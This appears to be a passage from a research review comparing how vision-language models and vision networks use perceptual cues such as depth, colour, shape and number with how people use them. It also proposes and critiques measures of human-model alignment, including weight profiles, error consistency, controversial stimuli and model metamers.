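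Several controls show that the choice of direction and tokens mattered. Adding random directions left accuracy at 41.5%, and adding the depth direction at the last token, where the model prepares its answer, raised it only to 47.6%. Reversing the depth direction moved answers the other way. Giving the model an estimated depth map raised accuracy slightly, to 51.8%, while telling it not to rely on size or height lowered accuracy to 36.0%.

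However, the push was large. In the rendered scenes, $\alpha$ was 1 for this model, so the added vector was as long as a typical token's entire activation vector. The experiment shows that the model responds to a strong depth signal, but not how much the signal normally matters. Without the push, Qwen3-VL-8B's preference between the objects varied only weakly with $z$ in the rendered scenes, though it followed $z$ more closely in photographs.

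Results for other models were less encouraging. The table gives accuracy before and after the push:

| Model | Rendered, height conflict | Rendered, size conflict | Photographs, height conflict | Photographs, size conflict | Photographs, consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 42.8 → 71.4% | 50.2 → 90.8% | 75.0 → 80.6% | 77.5 → 78.9% | 89.2 → 87.9% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 7.4 → 47.0% | 42.0 → 83.6% | 46.5 → 61.8% | 53.1 → 65.1% | 86.2 → 85.2% |
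| InternVL3-38B | 24.2 → 32.2% | 39.0 → 44.8% | 63.2 → 63.2% | 70.8 → 70.8% | 87.5 → 87.5% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 34.0 → 37.6% | 43.2 → 51.8% | 39.6 → 38.2% | 60.3 → 52.6% | 85.2 → 78.4% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 46.8 → 57.0% | 32.6 → 53.4% | 52.8 → 47.2% | 64.1 → 57.4% | 86.9 → 78.0% |

On photographs, the push made both Gemma-4 models worse in every condition. Most of Gemma-4-12B's new errors on consistent photographs came when $z$ was right, so they can't be explained by a wrong $z$ pushing the model towards the wrong answer. Zou and Marttinen point out that a failed intervention doesn't show that the depth information is missing. These models may use it in some other form, or not use it at all.

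Larger models may rely less on height to judge distance. In *Why Far Looks Up*, Min, Jung and colleagues (2026) placed objects on the floor, walls and ceiling of a simulated tunnel, so that height no longer indicated distance. Qwen2.5-VL-3B gave the right answer an average probability of 0.78 when the farther object was higher, but only 0.36 when it was lower. For the much larger Qwen3-VL-235B, the figures were 0.95 and 0.88. But on one set of ordinary photographs, the larger model's accuracy dropped from 73.3% to 41.7% when height was misleading. The farther object was lower in only about a tenth of that set's depth questions, so the drop would have little effect on the model's overall score.

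### How people use height and size

Zou and Marttinen write that any three-year-old can tell that a mug on the table is closer than the sofa behind it, but they tested no people. People use both of these cues. Kubota and Fukiage cite earlier evidence that an object's vertical position in a picture influences how people judge its depth. People may also misjudge depth when that position is misleading, but these studies don't show how often, so we can't tell whether the models do worse than people.

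Experiments in real space don't settle this, because people there have other information. In *Minimodularity and the Perception of Layout*, Bruno and Cutting (1988) noted that natural scenes contain more information about distance than an observer needs, and proposed that people add up the contributions of the cues. Cutting, Brady and colleagues (1992) later compared this model with a rival in *Selectivity, Scope, and Simplicity of Models*. Cue weights also vary with distance. According to *Depth discrimination of constant angular size stimuli in action space*, binocular cues become less useful beyond about 5 metres.

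When those cues are available, size can matter little. In *Conflicting ordinal and metric depth information interferes with depth matching*, the size of a letter's image on the retina had no overall effect on how accurately people matched its depth, though the letters appeared one at a time, which makes their sizes harder to compare. But *Familiar size affects the perceived size and distance of real objects* reports that knowing an object's usual size affects how far away it looks, even with both eyes open.

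A flat picture offers no useful difference between the two eyes' views, so people would probably rely on height and size more than they do in a real room. The height conflicts are also strange, because the closer object generally has to float above the floor to appear higher. A viewer who assumed that both objects were standing on the floor would choose the wrong one. People might do better than the models by using the fog and lighting, but testing this would require showing them the same scenes.

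### A blue strawberry

Researchers have also looked inside models whose knowledge conflicts with a picture, as with the purple bananas. In *Pixels Versus Priors*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025) recoloured photographs of familiar objects, making a strawberry blue, for example. When asked about "this" strawberry, three models named the colour in the picture more than 80% of the time. When asked about "most" strawberries, they gave the usual colour 84% to 87% of the time with an ordinary photograph, but only 38% to 47% with a recoloured one. The recoloured picture often overrode what the models knew about strawberries.

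Golovanevsky and colleagues followed this conflict through the network by applying the model's final output step to the activations of earlier layers. This shows which word would be most likely if processing stopped there. When they asked LLaVA-NeXT about the colour of most strawberries, the usual colour gained probability in the middle and later layers before the colour in the picture overtook it. Adding the average difference between the activations for "this" and "most" switched 90% to 94% of the targeted answers to the colour in the picture, while subtracting it switched only 46% to 57% back to the usual colour.

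Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, studied the opposite mistake, in which a model is shown a blue banana and answers that it is yellow. In all ten of their models, a probe could detect the colour from an early layer, about equally well whether or not the model then answered correctly. They conclude that the models detect the colour but fail to use it in their answers. The probe results support this, but two of their other arguments are weaker than they look.

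Across models, the final layer's preference for the colour in the picture correlated with success at 0.847. But that preference determines the answer, so a high correlation was to be expected. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues also replaced all the activations in one layer with those from a picture of a yellow banana, which changed between 60% and 84% of the answers to the usual colour. Since the question was the same, the remaining layers then received exactly the input they would get from a picture of a yellow banana, so "yellow" was the natural result.

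Swapping only the image tokens had most of the same effect, while swapping only the text tokens had almost none, so the colour information was still in the image tokens at that depth. Trying to correct the models by pushing activations towards the colour in the picture raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.8 percentage points.

Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, looked at the last token, where the model forms its answer. They searched five models for influential attention heads, small components that move information between tokens. At most 5% of the heads in any model had a strong effect. Silencing the ones that promoted the switch between knowledge and picture changed 68% to 96% of correct answers about an object's usual colour, but only 0.8% to 7.5% of correct answers about its colour in the picture. They conclude that models follow the picture by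 default and need these heads to override it.

However, they found the heads by comparing two questions about the same picture, so the heads may respond to the word "usually" instead of weighing the model's knowledge against the picture. When they compared two pictures with the same question, silencing the heads identified by that comparison changed up to 40.6% of the answers about the picture. Answering from the picture may therefore also depend on particular heads, at least in some models. The behavioural weights for text and image measure the outcome of a similar competition, but they can't show whether the losing answer was still present inside the model.

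### Weber's law in language models

Numbers offer a case in which the internal layout looks human and the behaviour is harder to interpret. Weber's law says that the smallest difference an observer can detect is proportional to the size of what it is comparing:

$$\frac{\Delta S}{S}=k$$

Someone who can barely tell 10 dots from 12 will need about 120 dots to notice a difference from 100. The constant $k$, here 0.2, is the Weber fraction. One explanation is that small quantities are more common, so a system with limited precision does best to space them widely and large ones closely, as on a logarithmic scale.

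In *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, Cacioli (2026) looked for such a scale in versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Cacioli recorded the models' activations for 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 and measured the distance between every pair. In every layer of the main analysis, the distances fitted a logarithmic scale better than a linear one, so 10 and 20 are about as far apart in these models as 100 and 200. Small numbers are also much more common than large ones in web text, which fits the limited-precision explanation, but Cacioli didn't test that explanation by training models on altered text.

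The models then compared quantities in different forms, such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight". Cacioli gives a human range of 0.10 to 0.25 for the Weber fraction. Llama's was 0.20, Qwen's 0.18 and Mistral's 0.53, but Qwen's true value could be anywhere from 0.04 to 1.5.

Llama also matches people less closely than it seems to. A simple observer with a noisy logarithmic sense of number might need a difference of 20% to be right three times out of four. That observer would be right about 57% of the time when the quantities differed by 5%, and almost always when one was three times the other. Llama scored 75% and 89% in those two cases. It was nearly perfect with ordinary digits, so many of its errors probably came from interpreting phrases such as "three dozen" rather than from an imprecise sense of number.

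Mistral, by contrast, scored 50% with digits because it kept choosing the same answer position. Cacioli interprets this to mean that the model has a number scale but can't use it to make comparisons. However, Llama and Mistral both scored above 97% on the digit comparisons in a later experiment, so the question's wording or format may explain the failure.

Llama and Mistral also laid out durations and distances logarithmically, but compared them no better than chance. The questions mixed units, such as minutes and hours, so the models may have failed at conversion. Cacioli had planned to repeat the test with a single unit but did not.

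An intervention on Llama showed the clearest gap between how a layer arranges numbers and how much that arrangement affects the answer. Pushing activations along the number direction in layer 5 changed the probability of Llama's answer by an average of 2.8 percentage points, about four times as much as pushing in a random direction. In layer 23, where the logarithmic layout was strongest, pushing along the number direction had only 1.2 times the effect of a random push. Later layers could still use number in a way that pushing along a single direction doesn't disturb. A researcher who chose a layer by similarity scores such as CKA would have picked the one where this intervention had the least effect.

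### Having a concept and deciding by it

A model can represent a human abstraction and still base its decisions on other evidence. Whether such a model shares the abstraction depends on whether "sharing" means only representing it or also using it to make decisions.

If sharing an abstraction means having the same internal code, Qwen3-VL-8B provides some evidence that models share human abstractions. One direction in its activations orders objects by depth, works for unfamiliar pairs of objects, and can change the model's answers. This does not show that the model and people have the same code, because the experimenters chose to look for depth and nobody compared the direction with human brain activity. Wentworth's hypothesis also concerns the structures a system uses, so a depth signal that a probe can read but that has no known influence on the answer, as in InternVL3-38B on photographs,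 is weak evidence.

If sharing an abstraction means using the same evidence, the depth conflicts would count against sharing only if people resisted the misleading cues better than the models did. The blue strawberry is a clearer failure, because a person who knows that strawberries are usually red wouldn't change that answer after seeing one blue strawberry, but the models often did.

If sharing an abstraction means having the same category, a model can share the human one and still give a wrong answer about depth. It may use "closer" the way people do but misjudge the distances, like someone who mistakes a distant mountain for a nearby hill. An experimenter could test this by adding a second picture of the scene from the side. A model with the human category should correct its answer when the new view makes the distances obvious.

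A model can have a concept without using it to make decisions, which also matters for the plan to find a human concept inside an AI system and point at it. An engineer who found the depth direction in Gemma-4-31B could read the depth order of objects from it, but strengthening it would make the model worse at judging real photographs.

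## Turning cue weights into a measure of alignment

A model can represent a concept but base its decisions on something else, so a measure of alignment should track how the model's decisions depend on the evidence. A single cue weight is a poor measure because two observers can give a cue the same weight when pictures are clear but different weights when they are less clear.

### A profile of weights

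Suppose an experimenter blurs the outlines of objects in steps and measures the weight of shape at each step. The numbers below are invented:

| Blurring of outlines | People (average) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.7 |
| Mild | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.7 |
| Moderate | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Severe | 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.7 |
| Mean | 0.675 | 0.663 | 0.7 |

Judged by their means, both models look human. But model A relies less on shape as the outlines get worse, as people do, while model B ignores the blur. The root-mean-square distance between two profiles captures this. If $m_k$ is the model's weight at level $k$, $h_k$ is the average human weight, and there are $n$ levels, then

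$$D=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}(m_k-h_k)^2}$$

The distance is 0.04 for model A and 0.19 for model B.

Whether 0.19 is large depends on how much people differ from one another. If the standard deviation between people is 0.1 at every level, a typical person's profile lies about 0.1 from the average. Model A is then closer to the average than most people are, and model B is almost twice as far from it as a typical person is.

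This comparison is too kind to model B. Someone who relies heavily on shape in clear pictures probably also does so in blurred ones, so most people's profiles should lie above or below the average throughout. Model B is below it at one end and above it at the other. The Mahalanobis distance takes such patterns into account:

$$d^2=(m-h)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(m-h)$$

Here $m$ and $h$ are the lists of weights, and $\Sigma$ is a table of how much people vary at each level and how their variations at different levels correlate. With four levels, people have an average $d^2$ of 4, and about one person in 20 exceeds 9.5 if the variation is normally distributed. If people's variations at different levels were unrelated, model A would score 0.75 and model B 15. If they had a correlation of 0.8, model A would score 3.5, still an ordinary value, and model B would score 74. However, $\Sigma$ contains ten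 separate numbers, and estimating them well takes far more than ten participants.

Measurement error also widens the apparent human range. If each person's measured weight has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.08, an observed standard deviation of 0.1 across people implies a true one of only $\sqrt{0.1^2-0.08^2}=0.06$. A noisy experiment therefore makes it easier for a model to fall within the human range. Measuring each person twice lets the experimenter estimate the variance due to error and subtract it.

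A constant weight could also be correct for model B if blur hardly impairs its perception of shape, so each observer's single-cue errors are still needed to distinguish poor weighting from a difference in how well the observer perceives each cue. The distance does have the advantage of requiring no fitting to human judgments. Such fitting often made the procedure tested by Avitan and Golan choose the wrong network.

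Researchers already compare profiles of thresholds in this way. *Marks, Channels, and Dead Ends* (2026) reports the smallest difference in correlation that a trained network could detect between two charts, at six starting levels of correlation. The researchers refitted older human data with the same type of curve they used for the network, so that a difference in method would not be mistaken for a difference in perception. At all six levels, the network's threshold was inside or right next to the 95% confidence interval for people. But that interval describes uncertainty about the human average, so it shrinks as more people take part. With enough participants, even a model that resembled an ordinary person would fall outside it. It is better to compare the model with the spread between individuals, which doesn't shrink as participants are added.

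### Comparing answers item by item

Two observers with identical profiles can still fail on different pictures. Error consistency measures whether their errors coincide. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares of items that each observer gets right, independent observers would both be right or both be wrong on a share

$$c_{\text{exp}}=p_1p_2+(1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

Error consistency compares this with the observed share, $c_{\text{obs}}$:

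$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Suppose a person and a model each get 80 of 100 pictures right, and 10 of their 20 errors are on the same pictures. They are both right on 70 pictures and both wrong on 10, so $c_{\text{obs}}$ is 0.80. If their errors were independent, the expected share would be 0.68, which gives $\kappa=0.12/0.32=0.375$. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) proved that when both observers are equally accurate, $\kappa$ can be read as the share of results that one copies from the other. Here, the model behaves as if it copied 37.5% of the person's results and produced the rest independently.

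In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) introduced error consistency as a measure for comparing networks with people. On the shape–texture conflict images, where they counted the shape as the right answer, error consistency was 0.331 between people and 0.068 between people and ResNet-50. For the brain-inspired CORnet-S, it was 0.066 with people and 0.711 with ResNet-50. They concluded that people and networks very probably use different strategies.

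That conclusion may be right, but the scores are low partly because the model and people differ so much in accuracy. ResNet-50 named the shape on 18% of the images, while people named it on about 78%. With accuracies that far apart, error consistency can't exceed about 0.12, so ResNet-50's 0.068 is more than half the maximum. The score rose to 0.195 for the version trained on repainted photographs, but some of that rise must reflect a smaller gap in accuracy. In the extreme case, an observer who makes no errors has an error consistency of zero with everyone who makes some.

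The scores are also noisy. Klein and colleagues calculated confidence intervals for 52 networks from a later study and confirmed that people resemble one another more than networks resemble people. But every network's interval overlapped those of its neighbours in the ranking. On Brain-Score, any of the ten highest-ranked models could have been second best. Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 trials per observer and items hard enough that observers get about 75% right.

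Decision variable correlation compares how strongly two observers lean towards an answer, so a difference in accuracy or a general preference for one answer matters much less. An older version estimates it from choices. Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, adapted it to internal activity:

1. Record each observer's activity for many pictures from two categories, such as cars and boats.
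2. Find the direction in the activity that best separates the categories.
3. Note each picture's position along that direction. A boat close to the boundary is one that the observer could almost take for a car.
4. Correlate the two observers' positions within each category. Across both categories together, any two observers who could tell cars from boats would have a high correlation.

Noise in the recordings lowers the correlation, so Qian and colleagues split each observer's neurons or units into halves and divide by how well the halves agree:

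$$\rho=\frac{r_{AB}}{\sqrt{r_{AA}\,r_{BB}}}$$

where $r_{AB}$ is the typical correlation between a half of A and a half of B, and $r_{AA}$ and $r_{BB}$ are the correlations between the two halves of each observer. With $r_{AB}=0.36$, $r_{AA}=0.8$ and $r_{BB}=0.45$, the corrected value is 0.6.

They applied the method to recordings of 100 visual neurons in each of two macaques, which had seen 3,200 pictures from eight categories:

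| Comparison | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| One monkey with the other | 0.57 |
| 43 standard ImageNet networks with monkeys | 0.29 |
| 9 networks trained to resist attacks, with monkeys | 0.27 |
| 13 networks trained on larger collections, with monkeys | 0.24 |

Among the 43 standard networks, the more accurate ones resembled the monkeys less (correlation −0.70). The attack-resistant networks had an average similarity of 0.69 to one another, so they had converged with each other but not with the monkeys. This is further evidence against treating agreement among models as a sign of shared natural concepts.

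In the 2020 study, networks were far more consistent with one another than people were. Qian and colleagues also showed that much of this came from how that study converted 1,000 ImageNet labels into 16 answers, which gave the networks common biases. With a classifier fitted to each observer's activity instead, error consistency on the monkey pictures was about 0.23 between networks and 0.22 between the monkeys.

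Two monkeys give only one monkey-to-monkey value, which isn't enough to estimate how much that value would vary. The monkeys also only looked at the pictures and didn't sort them, so the "decision" is one that a classifier could make from their neural activity. The monkeys themselves might have decided differently.

### Stimuli chosen to make models disagree

All these measures lose power when the stimuli are easy, because every candidate model then gives the human answer. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, proposed generating images on which two models confidently disagree. Whatever people answer, at least one model must be wrong about them. If model A should see a 7 and model B a 3, the simplest score for an image $x$ is

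$$c(x)=\min\{p_A(7\mid x),\;p_B(3\mid x)\}$$

An image that model A calls a 7 with probability 0.9 and model B calls a 3 with probability 0.8 scores 0.8, the lower of the two probabilities. A computer starts from random noise and changes the pixels little by little to raise the score. A cat with elephant skin would also be controversial between an observer that relies on outline and one that relies on fur, but with this method the experimenter doesn't have to guess in advance which cues the models use.

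Thirty people judged such images made for nine models of handwritten digits, and sixty judged those made for seven models of small photographs. People often saw nothing recognizable in images made to have two ordinary classifiers disagree. The models that best predicted people's judgments had learned how probable images are as well as how to label them. No model predicted people's judgments as well as other people's judgments did. The digit model that did best on the controversial images was worse than ordinary classifiers at predicting how people judged ordinary digits, so a ranking from controversial images alone would also have been misleading.

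In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) extended the method to four ImageNet classifiers trained to resist adversarial attacks. They searched the inputs of an image generator instead of individual pixels, so the 1,008 resulting images contained object-like forms. Each image was designed to make two models disagree about its category, and sixty people chose between the two models' answers. The majority choice among other viewers predicted a person's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time, while the models that the image targeted predicted it only 48.6% to 51.3% of the time.

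The figure near 50% follows from the experiment's design and is not itself a sign of poor alignment. Two targeted models always give opposite answers, so every human choice matches exactly one of them, and the average over all four models has to be about 50%. The experiment found that no model matched people more often than the others did. A model with human category boundaries would have matched people about 86% of the time, and the others would have fallen below 50%.

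Models that weren't used to make the images provide a fairer comparison. Seventeen other attack-resistant classifiers agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Like the profile distance, this comparison measures the gap between models and people against the differences between people, and by that standard the models are outside the human range. The comparison is still somewhat biased in favour of people, because the researchers chose images that make models of this kind disagree with each other, and nobody can yet generate images that do the same for two particular people.

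Testing every pair of models takes more work as the number of models grows. Feather, Lipshutz and colleagues (2024), in *Discriminating image representations with principal distortions*, instead look for two small changes to a photograph that best separate a whole group of models. For each model they calculate the ratio of its sensitivity to one change to its sensitivity to the other, and they choose the changes that make the logarithm of this ratio vary most between models. The ratio plays much the same role as a cue weight. An experimenter can then scale the changes until both affect a model equally, and test whether people find them equally noticeable. When the changes were scaled to match two of four simple models of early vision, one was obvious to the eye and the other invisible. Feather, Lipshutz and colleagues judged this by looking at the pictures themselves, so a proper experiment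 with people remains to be done.

### What observers ignore

Model metamers complement cue weights by revealing the information an observer discards rather than the information it uses. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) recorded a network's activity at one stage for a natural image, then altered random noise until it produced nearly the same activity. From that stage onwards, the network treats the two images as equivalent. If people discard the same information as the network, they should still recognize the object in the altered noise.

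Across ten vision networks, people recognized most metamers from early stages but performed close to chance on those from the latest stages, many of which looked like noise. Metamers of two speech networks also sounded like noise. Networks trained without labels gave similar results.

Training ResNet-50 on repainted photographs made it prefer shape but did not make its metamers easier for people to recognize. A network can therefore come close to the human preference for shape over texture and still treat an image that people find meaningless as equivalent to a picture of a cat. Adversarial training made metamers considerably easier to recognize, but people still recognized those from late stages of the network less well than natural images.

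Other networks mostly failed on the same metamers as people did, so much of what a network ignores is peculiar to that network. Making metamers for several networks at once might remove these peculiarities. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) reports that metamers made this way for convolutional networks can look natural and be recognizable. The approach failed for transformers, and groups of attack-resistant transformers produced metamers that looked natural but were hard to recognize.

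*Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) confirmed that other networks recognize late-stage metamers of a standard network poorly. It also introduced a different search method that found equivalent images much further from the original photograph, so metamers show only some of the image changes that don't affect a network.

Passing the test proves little by itself. A system that only copied its input would ignore nothing, so people would recognize all its metamers, even though the system couldn't recognize anything. The test also measures only how people perceive changes that models ignore. *MAME* describes a search for metamers that uses people's perceptual judgments as feedback, which could help explore the changes that people ignore.

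### Threats to a fair comparison

People in the original shape–texture experiment saw each image for a fraction of a second, while participants in Reznik and colleagues' study had no time limit. A classifier processes an image once, while a general-purpose assistant may reason about it at length. Short viewing makes people's perception less reliable, which changes the weights they should give to cues. Researchers can account for these differences by testing people at several viewing times and assistants with and without extended reasoning, then reporting which human profile each model profile resembles.

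Low image resolution can remove a cue before the model receives it. Hernández-Cámara and colleagues treated images of 256 by 256 pixels as covering 4 by 4 degrees of a person's view, which gives 64 pixels per degree. A pair of stripes, one light and one dark, needs at least two pixels, so the finest pattern these images can show has 32 pairs per degree. If a company's software shrank the image to half that width, any pattern finer than 16 pairs per degree would disappear, and the model would seem unable to detect fine texture. The experimenter should find out how the model's images are resized, show people the resized versions, and control how far they sit from the screen.

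The wording of a prompt can change a model's answers, so experimenters should write several versions in advance, measure a profile with each, and compare the spread of those profiles with the spread between people. If rewording changes the weight of shape by 0.1 in the example above, it matters as much as the difference between two people, and reporting a single distance would be misleading.

The answer format can create a bias that looks like a perceptual preference, as the conversion of 1,000 labels into 16 answers did. Athreya and Malladi faced a related problem when they compared assistants that answer in text with image encoders that don't give answers. They inferred the encoders' choices from their internal responses, in some tasks by fitting a small classifier. Such a classifier shows what the encoder's responses could support, and may make the encoder look better than it is. People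 and models should have the same options, in an order that varies from trial to trial. If the experimenter has to convert a model's output into an answer, the result should hold for more than one conversion method.

Averaging over people can produce a profile that nobody has. If half the participants weight shape at 0.9 throughout and the other half at 0.5, the average is 0.7 throughout, and Model B would match it without resembling any participant. To avoid this, the experimenter can calculate each person's profile before averaging and compare the model with individuals as well as with the average. Ideally, the experimenter would also test several copies of the model trained from different random starting points, since one copy may have quirks that the others lack.

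The choice of human benchmark matters for the same reason. On Reznik and colleagues' images, the majority answer among other viewers matched a person's answer 85.9% of the time, while a single other viewer's answer matched it 81.3% of the time. A model that scored 83% would be below the first benchmark but above the second.

Athreya and Malladi consider it an advantage that their tests reuse published experiments and so need no new participants. But a model may have memorized the human answers to famous stimuli, as with Keil's raccoon. To check for this, experimenters can generate new images by the old procedure, collect new human answers, and keep both private until after the test. If a model is much more human-like on the published images than on the new ones, memorization is probably the reason.

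### What matching profiles can't show

A profile contains only the cues that someone varied. Golan and colleagues give the example of a network that distinguishes pets from wild animals by traces the camera leaves in the image, because owners photograph pets with phones and professionals photograph wild animals with better equipment. An experiment on shape and texture would process all its images in the same way, so it would not measure the weight of this cue. Controversial stimuli and metamers can reveal cues that nobody thought of, but no finite set of tests can rule out further cues.

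Equal weights can also come from different internal codes. One observer might estimate how blurred each outline is and calculate the weight of shape from that. Another might have memorized four weights for the four levels of blur in the experiment. Their profiles would be identical until the experimenter used a fifth level or replaced the blur with fog. These tests can distinguish a calculation from a short list of memorized weights, but no measurement of observers' answers could distinguish two calculations that give the same weights under every condition.
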